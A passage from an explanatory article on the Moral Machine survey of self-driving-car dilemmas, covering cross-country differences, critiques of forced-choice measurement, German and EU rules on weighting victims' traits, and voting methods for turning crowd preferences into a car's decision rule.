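The preferences for younger people and for people of higher status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people more than the other clusters did, and their preference for humans over pets was weaker. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people crossing legally were similar in all three clusters.

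Because of the rescaling, a low score means a weaker preference than elsewhere, not necessarily the opposite one. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the example of Japan, whose preference for saving more lives was the weakest of the 130 countries. The effect there was still 0.374, so Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 69% of the time. Estimates from the smallest samples are also less precise. If 101 people complete one session each, they give about 200 answers on age, and by a rough calculation chance alone would typically shift the country's age effect by about 0.06.

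The team then used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, to compare the effects with other facts about the countries. Visitors from more individualistic countries had stronger preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young (correlations of 0.50 and 0.43 across 87 countries). Visitors from richer countries and countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally, though these correlations were only about 0.3. Awad and colleagues suggested that people in countries with weaker institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more (0.41).

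These correlations are some evidence that the answers reflect more than random clicking. They don't show what caused the differences, and the researchers didn't try to establish that. Because the correlations compare countries rather than individuals, they also can't show that an individualistic person in Japan would answer like an American.

### What an average can hide

An AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly it affects their choices. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers.

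The average marginal component effect (AMCE) can favour men even when most visitors would rather save women. Suppose 100 visitors judge dilemmas between men and women. Sixty would rather save women, but they care more about who is crossing legally and who is in the car, so they spare the women only 55% of the time. The other forty care a great deal about saving men and spare the women only 10% of the time. Together, the visitors spare the women in 37% of cases and the men in 63%, so the AMCE favours men by 0.26.

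The average is still the right figure for some purposes. If every car in these scenarios followed the choice of a randomly picked visitor, women would survive 37% of the time. But the AMCE is not a count of the people who favor sparing a group. To count them, researchers would need to ask each person about the same feature many times, and one Moral Machine session has only two dilemmas devoted to each feature. A similar problem arises when analysts give each country a single set of preferences, as *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does in treating countries as voters. A country whose people strongly disagree can look the same as one whose people share a weak preference.

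Averaging over the other features can also hide cases where two features matter in combination. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for such combinations in 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. They began with a simple model that gives each character a value, adds up the values on each side, and subtracts penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of choices, while a neural network, which can learn any combination of features, predicted 76.8%. The researchers then studied the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most and added features to the simple model to account for them, which raised its accuracy to 76.8%.

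The small gain shows that adding up values works well for most dilemmas, but the exceptions are morally interesting. For example, if an adult joins each side of a dilemma between a girl and an old woman, the simple model predicts no change, because the two adults cancel out. Yet when the girl was crossing illegally, visitors judged her side more harshly if an adult was with her than if she was alone. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that people excuse a child who doesn't know better, but not a child and an adult together.

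They tested this and two other patterns in new experiments after registering their predictions. For the children, three of the four differences they predicted appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons where they expected no difference showed none. In another experiment, participants chose between a person and a dog, and they saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other people. In the third, which used crossings with no signal, participants treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally, but gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

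The reanalysis also found one dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 respondents let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so. Agrawal and colleagues treated the 99.4% result as noise. A large total number of responses doesn't make every individual result reliable, and an analyst who looked for the most surprising dilemmas would find errors like this one first.

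### Who answered and what they were told

The visitors chose to take part, and the site spread as people shared their results online. Of those who gave their details, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The sample is large enough that chance barely affects the estimated age effect, which has a standard error of 0.0008, but adding more young men would not make the sample more representative.

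Awad and colleagues compared their US visitors with census data. They sorted people into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, and had at least one visitor in 280 of them. They then gave more weight to visitors from under-represented groups. The order and direction of the effects stayed the same except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. This makes the strong preferences more credible, but the reweighting assumes that, for example, older women who visit such a website think like those who don't. The team did not do this for the other 129 countries.

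The worldwide figures give more weight to countries that supplied more visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Giving every country equal weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues did not reweight the answers, arguing that their visitors resemble the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That is a reason to consult them as future passengers, but the cars could also hit people who would never buy one.

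The pictures gave visitors more information than any car would have. Icons identified characters as executives, criminals or pregnant women, and a skull meant certain death. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Because the outcomes were certain, the answers don't measure how people would weigh a small chance of killing one person against a larger chance of injuring several, which is closer to what a car's software has to estimate. Some visitors may also have misread the icons. Those who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences, so the published effects may be too small, unless people who read descriptions tend to have stronger views anyway.

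Visitors also could not decline to choose between the groups. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) offered 102 people a third option that ignored personal features, such as leaving the car on its course whoever was in the way. Participants chose it about two thirds of the time.

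## Whether a rule may count age, sex or status

A survey's designers choose which differences between people to test and which answers to allow. The Moral Machine compared people by age, sex, fitness and social status, but not by race, religion or disability. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of its designers, later said the team had included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide policy (Hölzer, *Enter Technico*, 2025).

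Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, imagined a version of the Moral Machine site that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean that people wanted cars to choose by race. Bigman and Gray suspected that the results on sex, age and status were misleading for the same reason, and they tested this by changing the answer options.

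### Adding a third answer

For the first of three studies, the researchers recruited about 3,000 people in two samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations by age, sex and ethnicity. They removed 647 people who failed at least one attention check, such as a question about what day yesterday was, which left 1,174 in the US and 1,178 in the UK.

Participants answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature. The survey randomly assigned 1,129 of them to choose between two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or killing elderly people to save children. The other 1,223 could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

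The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, so the new sample and simpler questions had made little difference by themselves. Adding a third option, equal treatment, changed the results greatly. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

The two groups should have held similar views, since each person got one of the two versions at random. Only 2.1% of people rejected equal treatment of men and women, so at least 85.6% must prefer equal treatment but save women when they have to choose. A forced choice about one feature cannot show whether people hold a preference as a conviction or use it only to break a tie. In the Moral Machine, where visitors could decide by other features instead, the preference for women was weak.

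People may have liked the third option because it alone didn't mention killing. In the second study, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it for 843 Americans to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it, including for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The main change was that 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

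Sources disagree on how many participants would still save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report in a 2025 book that 81.6% would, and that 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer, reviewing the book, reads the supplementary data for the second study with the two figures swapped. The book's version fits the article better, because group size was the only topic in the first study on which equal treatment was not the most common answer, and Bigman and Gray named lawfulness as the only substantial departure from that study.

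In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One decided by structural features only, and the other also considered personal features. The first car got 89.9% of the votes. But this was a forced choice too, and it bundled the personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore sex and status had no car that matched their view, and may have picked the first as the less bad option. The result is therefore strong evidence against counting all of these features together, but weaker evidence against counting age alone.

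### The reply from the Moral Machine team

The Moral Machine's researchers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agreed that how researchers measure preferences can change the results, but thought the new method had its own problems. In the first study, two of the three answers used the word "kill" and the third did not. They pointed out that the third answer could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

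The second study's wording was in between, and Awad and colleagues noted that it reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study used an American online panel instead of matched samples from two countries. Even after the drop, most participants wanted cars to ignore sex, age, fitness and status.

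Awad and colleagues also defended the original design, arguing that a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could decide on another basis, such as always letting the car stay on course. If millions of visitors had done this, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero. Awad and colleagues conceded that no visitor could say outright that age shouldn't count.

Some visitors could say that they wanted equal treatment, in a previously unpublished part of the experiment. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors could choose equal treatment by leaving or placing it in the middle. The midpoint had no description that might make it sound better or worse than the ends. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the dilemmas. More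 than 99% of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider, and the data come from these 585,531 people.

On the sliders, users clearly wanted cars to favour humans over pets, larger groups, younger people and people crossing legally. The midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers, all of which had shown weak effects in the dilemmas. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but favoured equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues suggested that the dilemmas had picked up an implicit bias that the same people would not want a car to act on.

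The sliders are good evidence that the preference for the young was more than a product of the forced choice. However, their starting positions may have influenced where users left them. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question, but they may still have left it close to where it started. Users had also just compared victims in 13 dilemmas, and they came from the Moral Machine's self-selected audience.

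### Why the answers on age differ

Paulo and colleagues argue that people who choose the answer "treat them equally" mainly want impartiality, meaning that personal features should not influence the car's decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing a victim, but it does not determine how the car should choose.

They illustrate this with a car that is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or stay on course and kill both. Under an impartial rule to stay on course, the car would kill both. An impartial rule to save as many people as possible would make the car swerve but would not determine which way. The designers would have to combine rules, for example by having the car swerve in a random direction.

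In their own study, Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced "treat equally" with a definite rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Participants accepted staying on course 76.1% of the time, random choice 67.0% and alternation 61.1%. Their support for impartiality depended heavily on how the victims differed. They chose the impartial rule in 89.5% of the dilemmas between a man and a woman and in 73.5% of those between a doctor and a homeless person. Between a child and an elderly person, they chose it in only 41.2% of dilemmas and favoured the child in the other 58.8%.

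| Third answer on offer | People who could choose it | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 1,223 in the US and UK | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 843 in the US | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite rule, such as staying on course | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Large majorities wanted cars to ignore sex under all three wordings. The share who wanted cars to ignore age fell from a majority to a minority as the third answer became more specific. The samples also differed, and the last was so small that chance could have shifted its figure on age by up to about ten percentage points. Still, the pattern makes sense if some people like the idea of treating everyone equally but reconsider when they see that it could mean running over a child.

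The Moral Machine's dilemmas measure how much people care about one feature compared with another, but cannot record a refusal to count a feature. Questions with a third answer record that refusal, but don't show how much people would give up to keep the feature from counting. The sliders let people express either equality or a degree of preference, but don't make them face a particular trade-off. Awad and colleagues left open whether the methods measure a single stable set of preferences or different parts of views that are still inconsistent. To find out, researchers could put several wordings to the same people and ask those who change their answers to explain why.

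### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Under Rule 7, cars "must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property" if this can prevent injury to people. The commission recognised that this simple rule could go wrong, for example if the damaged property were a tanker full of oil, but adopted it because cars could not yet make more complicated assessments.

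Rule 7 is consistent with Moral Machine visitors' preference for humans over pets. However, visitors were also more willing to spare a dog than a criminal, which conflicts with the rule. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall gave the preference for a dog over a criminal as an example of the public suggesting something unethical.

Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in an unavoidable accident. The list leaves out social status, but "any distinction" seems broad enough to cover it. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

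Those last two parts of Rule 9 look contradictory, since a car that minimises injuries will sometimes hit one person instead of five. The Ethics Commission began its explanation with a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, which struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission thought programming a car in advance was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everybody's interest beforehand.

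Suppose that six people are equally likely to occupy any of six places on a road, five in the car's path and one to the side. Each person has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car always stays on course and a one-in-six chance if it always swerves, so all six would want it to swerve, as long as they don't know their places. The argument depends on each person being equally likely to be in any of the places. Somebody who usually walks alone is more likely to be the one at the side and might lose from the same rule. The commission accepted such programming only if it reduced the risk to every road user in equal measure.

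The commission called every killing by an autonomous vehicle wrong and held that nobody has a duty to be sacrificed for others. It did not conclude that a car may kill one person to save several in an actual emergency. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them to save, so they recommended further study.

Rule 8 gives another reason to be cautious about programming any such choice. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide that the driver was not to blame. The Ethics Commission thought that programmers could not turn such a judgment into a general rule in advance, because it depends on the circumstances of the case.

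The commission could only advise, but in 2021 the German parliament made part of its advice binding. The Bundestag's bill justified a national law by the lack of harmonised international rules. The provision is now section 1e of Germany's road traffic act, which parliament last amended in May 2026. Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes it, a car that drives itself without a human driver needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

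- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The third requirement would prohibit a car from using the Moral Machine's results on age, sex, fitness or status. The section doesn't list the characteristics, so a court might have to decide whether crossing against the signal is one of them. The section also doesn't mention the number of people at risk. Group size is not a characteristic of anyone in the group, so the third requirement does not seem to prevent a car from counting people, and the first requirement may be a reason to count them. The section does not include Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims.

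A car with EU approval, even from another member state, may operate in Germany only if it also meets the technical requirements of Section 1e, including those on accident avoidance.

### EU and UN rules in late 2026

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) contains an independent expert group's recommendations to the EU on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Unlike the German statute, these recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

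Manufacturers must follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) to get EU approval for the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. The regulation is in force and was last updated in March 2026. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. A fleet could meet this requirement by lowering the total risk while raising the risk to one group, such as pedestrians. The regulation leaves member states free to make rules on how these vehicles operate safely in traffic.

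For less automated cars, the rules on swerving remove much of the dilemma. UN Regulation 157, which is binding in the EU, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a human stays ready to take over. As Hölzer explains, such a car may swerve to avoid a crash only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in its new path and doesn't force another vehicle to brake too hard. It could swerve into an empty lane, but not into one pedestrian to save five. Thomson thought her passer-by may turn the trolley towards the one, but the regulation doesn't allow designers to program these cars to do the equivalent, so they have no need to compare the personal features of people in different lanes.

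A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They will take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They won't automatically apply everywhere, because countries that belong to the underlying agreement can give notice that they disagree or do not intend to apply them (United Nations, notice to members, 2026).

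### Whether a car may spare a child

German law matches most people's views about sex and social status, at least when surveys let them choose equal treatment, but it conflicts with many people's views about children. Moral Machine visitors favoured the young both in the dilemmas and on the sliders, as did most of the answers on age in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A manufacturer that programmed a car in Germany to act on this preference would break the law. However, most participants in the two Bigman and Gray studies that offered equal treatment would have supported the ban on counting age, so it is not certain that most people disagree with the law.

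Several arguments favour sparing the child. A child usually has more years left to live, so a rule that maximises future well-being will tend to favour the young. The worst-off rule can lead to the same choice if it compares whole lives, because someone who dies at eight has had a far shorter life than someone who dies at eighty. Age also differs from race and sex in that everybody who grows old was once a child. If cars had always protected children first, each person would have benefited when young and been disadvantaged when old.

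The last argument does not cover people who are old today. They had no such protection from self-driving cars as children, so a new rule would only raise their risk. It would therefore fail the German commission's condition that programming in advance must reduce the risk to everyone in equal measure.

Opponents of counting age also appeal to equality before the law. Paulo and Kirchmair accept in their book that neither public opinion nor moral theory settles the matter, since Kantian ethics forbids counting age and utilitarian ethics supports it. They propose human rights as a tie-breaker and conclude that cars should ignore age, because most legal systems prohibit age discrimination. Hölzer doubts that this adds an independent reason, because the human right to equality may rest on the moral ideas already in dispute. This is a fair objection to the tie-breaker as a moral argument, but a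 legislator still has a reason to follow the tie-breaker, since a law that contradicts the country's other discrimination laws would need a special justification.

Someone who would save a child before an old man may not want a car to rank a woman of thirty above a woman of fifty. The Moral Machine's age effect does not separate these preferences, because it combines children with younger adults. Legislators could make a narrow exception for children, which would be closer to what many people seem to want than a general ranking by age, although the German statute permits neither.

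Public reaction could be a reason for or against letting a rule count these traits. Awad and colleagues argue that lawmakers should know what people want because deaths that offend the public could derail the industry. People might well be outraged if a car killed a child when it could have hit an adult, but they might also be outraged to learn that a company had programmed its cars to kill the elderly. Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by De Freitas and Cikara (2021) in which participants objected to cars that deliberately killed members of one social group, even a group they did not favour.

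Cars cannot yet reliably apply an age rule. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are present. Bigman and Gray see an advantage in this, because a car that cannot detect a personal feature cannot discriminate by it on purpose, though it can still put some people at greater risk by accident. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and a system will also be worse at recognising them if they seldom appear in its training data. Developers have to label the children in the data and test separately how well the car detects them to correct this. They would then be considering age in order to protect children and adults equally well, without giving a child's life more weight in a crash.

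## Turning many people's choices into one decision rule

Banning cars from considering age still leaves engineers with other questions, such as whether a car may hit one person who is crossing legally to spare two who are not. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed settling such questions by vote. People can't vote during a crash, so the researchers used Moral Machine answers to estimate how they would vote, and turned the estimates into a rule that a car could apply instantly. They intended the rule only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

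### From answers to a rule

The system has four steps: data collection, learning, summarization and aggregation. For data collection, the researchers took 18,254,285 forced choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine site, about 14 each. They described every option with 23 numbers. Twenty are counts of each kind of character, such as girls, male athletes or dogs. The other three give the total number of characters, whether they are in the car, and whether they are crossing legally.

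Learning means estimating how much each voter cares about each feature. The model gives every voter one weight per feature. To find a voter's average utility for option *x*, multiply each feature of *x* by the voter's weight for it and add up the results. If β stands for the whole list of weights, this sum is β·*x*. People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds random noise to each utility and assumes that the voter picks whichever option then scores higher. The probability that the voter picks *x* over another option *z* is:

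P(*x* beats *z*) = Φ(β·*x* − β·*z*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of 2 gives 98%. For each voter, the researchers looked for the weights that made that voter's answers most likely.

The model adds up the features separately, so it misses the effects of combining them, but the reanalysis by Agrawal and colleagues suggests that this reduces its accuracy only slightly.

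The learning step produced 1.3 million lists of weights, too many for a car to consult in a split second. In the summarization step, the researchers therefore combined them into a single list by averaging all the voters' weights for each feature.

The car aggregates, or combines, people's judgments when it faces a dilemma. It scores each available option with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score.

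### What the theorem guarantees

The researchers proved that picking the highest score is closely related to holding a vote. Because of the noise, the averaged weights describe an imaginary electorate. If the weights give swerving left a 70% chance of beating swerving right, then 70% of the voters in that electorate prefer to swerve left.

A programmer could hold an election in this population, but would have to choose a voting rule, and voting rules can disagree when there are three or more options. Plurality picks the option with the most first choices, for example, while the Borda count gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. Theorem 4.1 in the paper makes the choice of rule much less important. It covers every voting rule that meets three conditions:

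- Anonymity: the rule treats all voters alike.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Monotonicity: if voters move a winning option up their rankings, it still wins, and no losing option becomes a winner.

Plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules meet all three. Under any such rule, the option with the highest average utility either wins the imaginary election or ties for first place.

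To see why, suppose that option A has a higher average utility than option B. Any ranking that puts A above B is then at least as common in the imaginary electorate as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Now suppose that a rule chooses B and rejects A. If every voter swapped A and B, B would on balance move up and A would move down, so a monotonic rule would still choose B and reject A. But A would now hold the position that B held before, so a neutral rule would have to choose A. A rule that is both monotonic and neutral therefore cannot choose B and reject A.

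The researchers also proved that the car's choice stays the same when a losing option is removed, which ordinary elections do not guarantee. Suppose that half the voters rank five options in the order *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. The Borda count picks *x*. If *u* and *v* turn out to be impossible, it picks *y* instead, although no voter has changed their ranking of *x* and *y*. The car will not switch like this when it detects that a lane it had not chosen is blocked, because it scores each option independently of the others.

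Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended this approach to more voting rules. They argued that a designer could justify a car's decision by citing the good properties of all the rules that select it.

That justification depends on how well the imaginary electorate resembles the real one. Theorem 4.1 applies to the summary model produced by the averaging, so it doesn't guarantee that the averaging preserved what the original voters wanted.

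### When the average overrules the majority

An example with three voters shows how the two can differ. A car must hit either one child or three adults. Each option is written as (people spared, children spared). Option A spares the three adults, so it is (3, 0). Option B spares the child, so it is (1, 1).

| | Weight per person | Extra weight per child | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
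| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Voter 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | B |
| Average | 0.83 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 3.5 | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A, but the averaged weights choose B. In the imaginary electorate that these weights describe, about 84% of voters prefer B, so every voting rule that the theorem covers would choose B. The theorem holds for that electorate but doesn't apply to the three original voters, who would choose A by majority vote.

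Averaging changes the result because it counts the size of each voter's preference. Voters 1 and 2 favour A by one point each, while voter 3 favours B by five. Some people might welcome this, since a majority vote ignores how much a decision matters to each voter. But the Moral Machine never asked visitors how strongly they felt. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so it gives larger weights to people whose answers are more predictable. Voter 3 may just have answered more consistently than the others. If we rescale the three lists of weights to the same overall length, the average chooses A.

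Noothigattu and colleagues used averaging as a compromise. They wanted a summary that reproduced the voters' rankings as closely as possible, but knew of no straightforward way to calculate one. Instead, they proved that the average comes closest to reproducing the voters' mean utility for each option. They suggested that sorting voters into a few types, with a separate model for each, might improve the summary, though the theorem would no longer apply.

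### How closely the rule matches its voters

The researchers tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They estimated the weights from the voters' answers and checked whether the estimated weights led to the same winner as the true ones. With ten features and five options, the winners matched in 84.3% of cases when each voter answered 30 questions, and in 92.4% when each answered 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

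Moral Machine visitors answered only about 14 questions each, and the model had 23 weights to estimate for each visitor, so many of the individual estimates must be poor. Noothigattu and colleagues accepted that 14 answers might be too few, but they expected much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also pointed to later work that improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's.

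To test the summarization step, the researchers compared the averaged weights with a Borda count across the individual voter models, estimated by sampling. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Reversals like the one in the three-voter example therefore seem to be uncommon in the Moral Machine data.

However, both methods used the same learned weights, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake in those weights. The 98.2% figure shows that replacing 1.3 million models with one average loses little. The researchers could not measure how often the car would choose what the real visitors would, because they did not know how those visitors would have voted in the test cases.

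### Objections to crowdsourced rules

Even a perfectly accurate rule of this kind would only reproduce what people choose, and a popular choice can be wrong. The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects that visitors to the Moral Machine reacted to the pictures without reasoning about them. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) quotes his conclusion that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Etienne thinks people should settle moral questions by argument, not by voting. The abstract of his talk at the University of Oxford calls theories of computational social choice, the field that studies such voting methods, a "great danger" for democracies.

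In reply to the general point, Noothigattu and colleagues argued that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so machines need some approximation in the meantime. They suggested that as people agree on legal or ethical principles, designers could add them to the system and use the vote only in cases those principles don't settle. The Moral Machine's designers have also said that policy experts, rather than voters in a referendum, should make the final rules.

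This makes the proposal more modest, but somebody still has to decide what to put to the vote. The researchers asked whether features like gender and profession should affect who lives and dies. A designer who sets those weights to zero makes a moral decision before anybody votes.

Etienne also objects that the voters were disproportionately tech-savvy. Visitors to the site were mostly young men, whereas a car could hit anyone. Noothigattu and colleagues replied that their method doesn't depend on this website. Some of them had used it with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices correctly. A similar panel for cars could include older pedestrians, cyclists and parents.

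But a majority can outvote a minority on the minority's own safety even if everybody takes part. Suppose 20% of voters are old and the other 80% want cars to spare the young. A majority vote would put the old at greater risk whenever a car had to choose between the two groups, even if all the old voters objected.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging affects such a minority. They imagined two groups, each of which agrees on a single list of weights. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and all the arrows have the same length. The wider the angle between the two groups' arrows, the more often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all random dilemmas. The average arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's. If the angle between the groups is θ and the average lies at an angle φ from the majority,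 the average gives the minority's preferred answer in φ/θ of the dilemmas on which the groups disagree.

For a minority with a share α of the population, the angle φ follows from this formula:

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

Under the formula, a minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, and in about 13% if they disagree on five-sixths. Averaging therefore gives a minority less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree on more dilemmas.

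In the three-voter example, by contrast, averaging gave the minority voter too much influence because that voter's weights were much larger than the others'. Averaging can give a minority too much or too little influence, depending partly on how predictable people's answers are.

People who knew that their answers would program real cars might also exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues showed that the majority can always bring the average exactly to its true weights by exaggerating in the opposite direction from the minority. In some cases, the two groups reach a stable point, where neither could do better by changing its answers. At any such point, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and have almost opposite views, there is no stable point.

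### Giving a minority its share

Feffer and colleagues considered two alternatives to the average. Taking the median of each weight would remove the reason to exaggerate, but in their two-group model the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Following one randomly chosen voter would give a 30% minority its way 30% of the time, and nobody would gain by lying, but a single person's views would decide a matter of life and death. Feffer and colleagues concluded that a better voting method would not be enough, and that people with conflicting values also need ways to debate and reconcile them.

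Nagler and Helbing (2018) proposed randomizing decisions so that everyone has the same weight. If three-quarters of voters would spare a child rather than an old man, following a random voter would spare the old man only a quarter of the time, whereas a fair lottery between the two would give him an even chance. Nagler and Helbing argued that favouring any group would weaken the incentive to reduce risks for everyone. Their lottery protects people from being outvoted, but like Taurek's coin toss, it gives no extra weight to a larger group if each side has the same chance.

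Another approach is to share out decisions over time. If the same 51% of voters agree on everything, they win every decision under majority vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies voting rules that would give them about half. Under these rules, a group that has lost several votes gains influence over later ones.

To try this on Moral Machine data, Chandak and colleagues trained a preference model for each of 197 countries and gave each model one vote. They held 100 rounds of voting, each with 100 options generated to make the countries disagree. For comparison, they trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country.

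In 84% of rounds, the combined model chose the option that would have received the most votes in a simple vote. Taking equal samples from every country had therefore not produced a compromise between their views. Five rules designed to share out decisions satisfied the countries more equally and raised satisfaction among the least satisfied quarter.

Sharing decisions over time makes sense for a university department that hires someone every year, because a group that loses this year can win the next. It makes less sense for crashes. Somebody who dies in one crash gains nothing if the next car follows a rule they would have preferred, and two cars in identical situations might treat their victims differently. Chandak and colleagues warned that their experiment does not show that such models are ready to automate moral decisions.

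### Letting a minority block a policy

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Chris Dong and five colleagues gave minorities a veto instead. They did not try to pick a single winner. They asked which options a society should consent to at all, leaving the final choice among those options for later. In their method, voters say how good they think each option is and also which options they accept. There are three grounds for excluding an option:

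- Sufficient support: too few voters accept it.
- Minority protection: it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A decisively better option: for example, everyone accepts some other option but not this one.

For minority protection, the researchers adapted an idea called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if it meets two conditions:

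1. The share of all options that every member of the group prefers to this one is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*.
2. No member of the group accepts the option.

Suppose ten people vote on five policies for self-driving cars, one of which is always to spare the younger group. Seven voters accept this policy. The other three, who are old, reject it and rank it last, so they all prefer the other four policies, a share of 0.8. That share exceeds 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, so the three can block the policy even though 70% of the voters accept it. Two old voters could not block it, because they would need a share greater than 0.8. The three also could not block a policy they all ranked second to last, because they would agree on at most three better policies, a share of 0.6.

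In general, a group with 30% of the votes can block roughly the worst 30% of the options if its members agree on which options are worst. If they reject an option but disagree about what would be better, their veto is weaker, so an option that nearly everyone rejects can go unblocked.

The researchers fixed this with an approval-weighted version, which uses the same two conditions but divides the size of the group by the number of voters who accept the option, not by the number of all voters. In the example, the three old voters would now need a share greater than 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. If they all ranked the same policy last, they could also block their second-worst policy, even if the other seven voters accepted it. The approval-weighted veto also excludes every option that fewer than half of the voters accept, because more voters then reject it than accept it.

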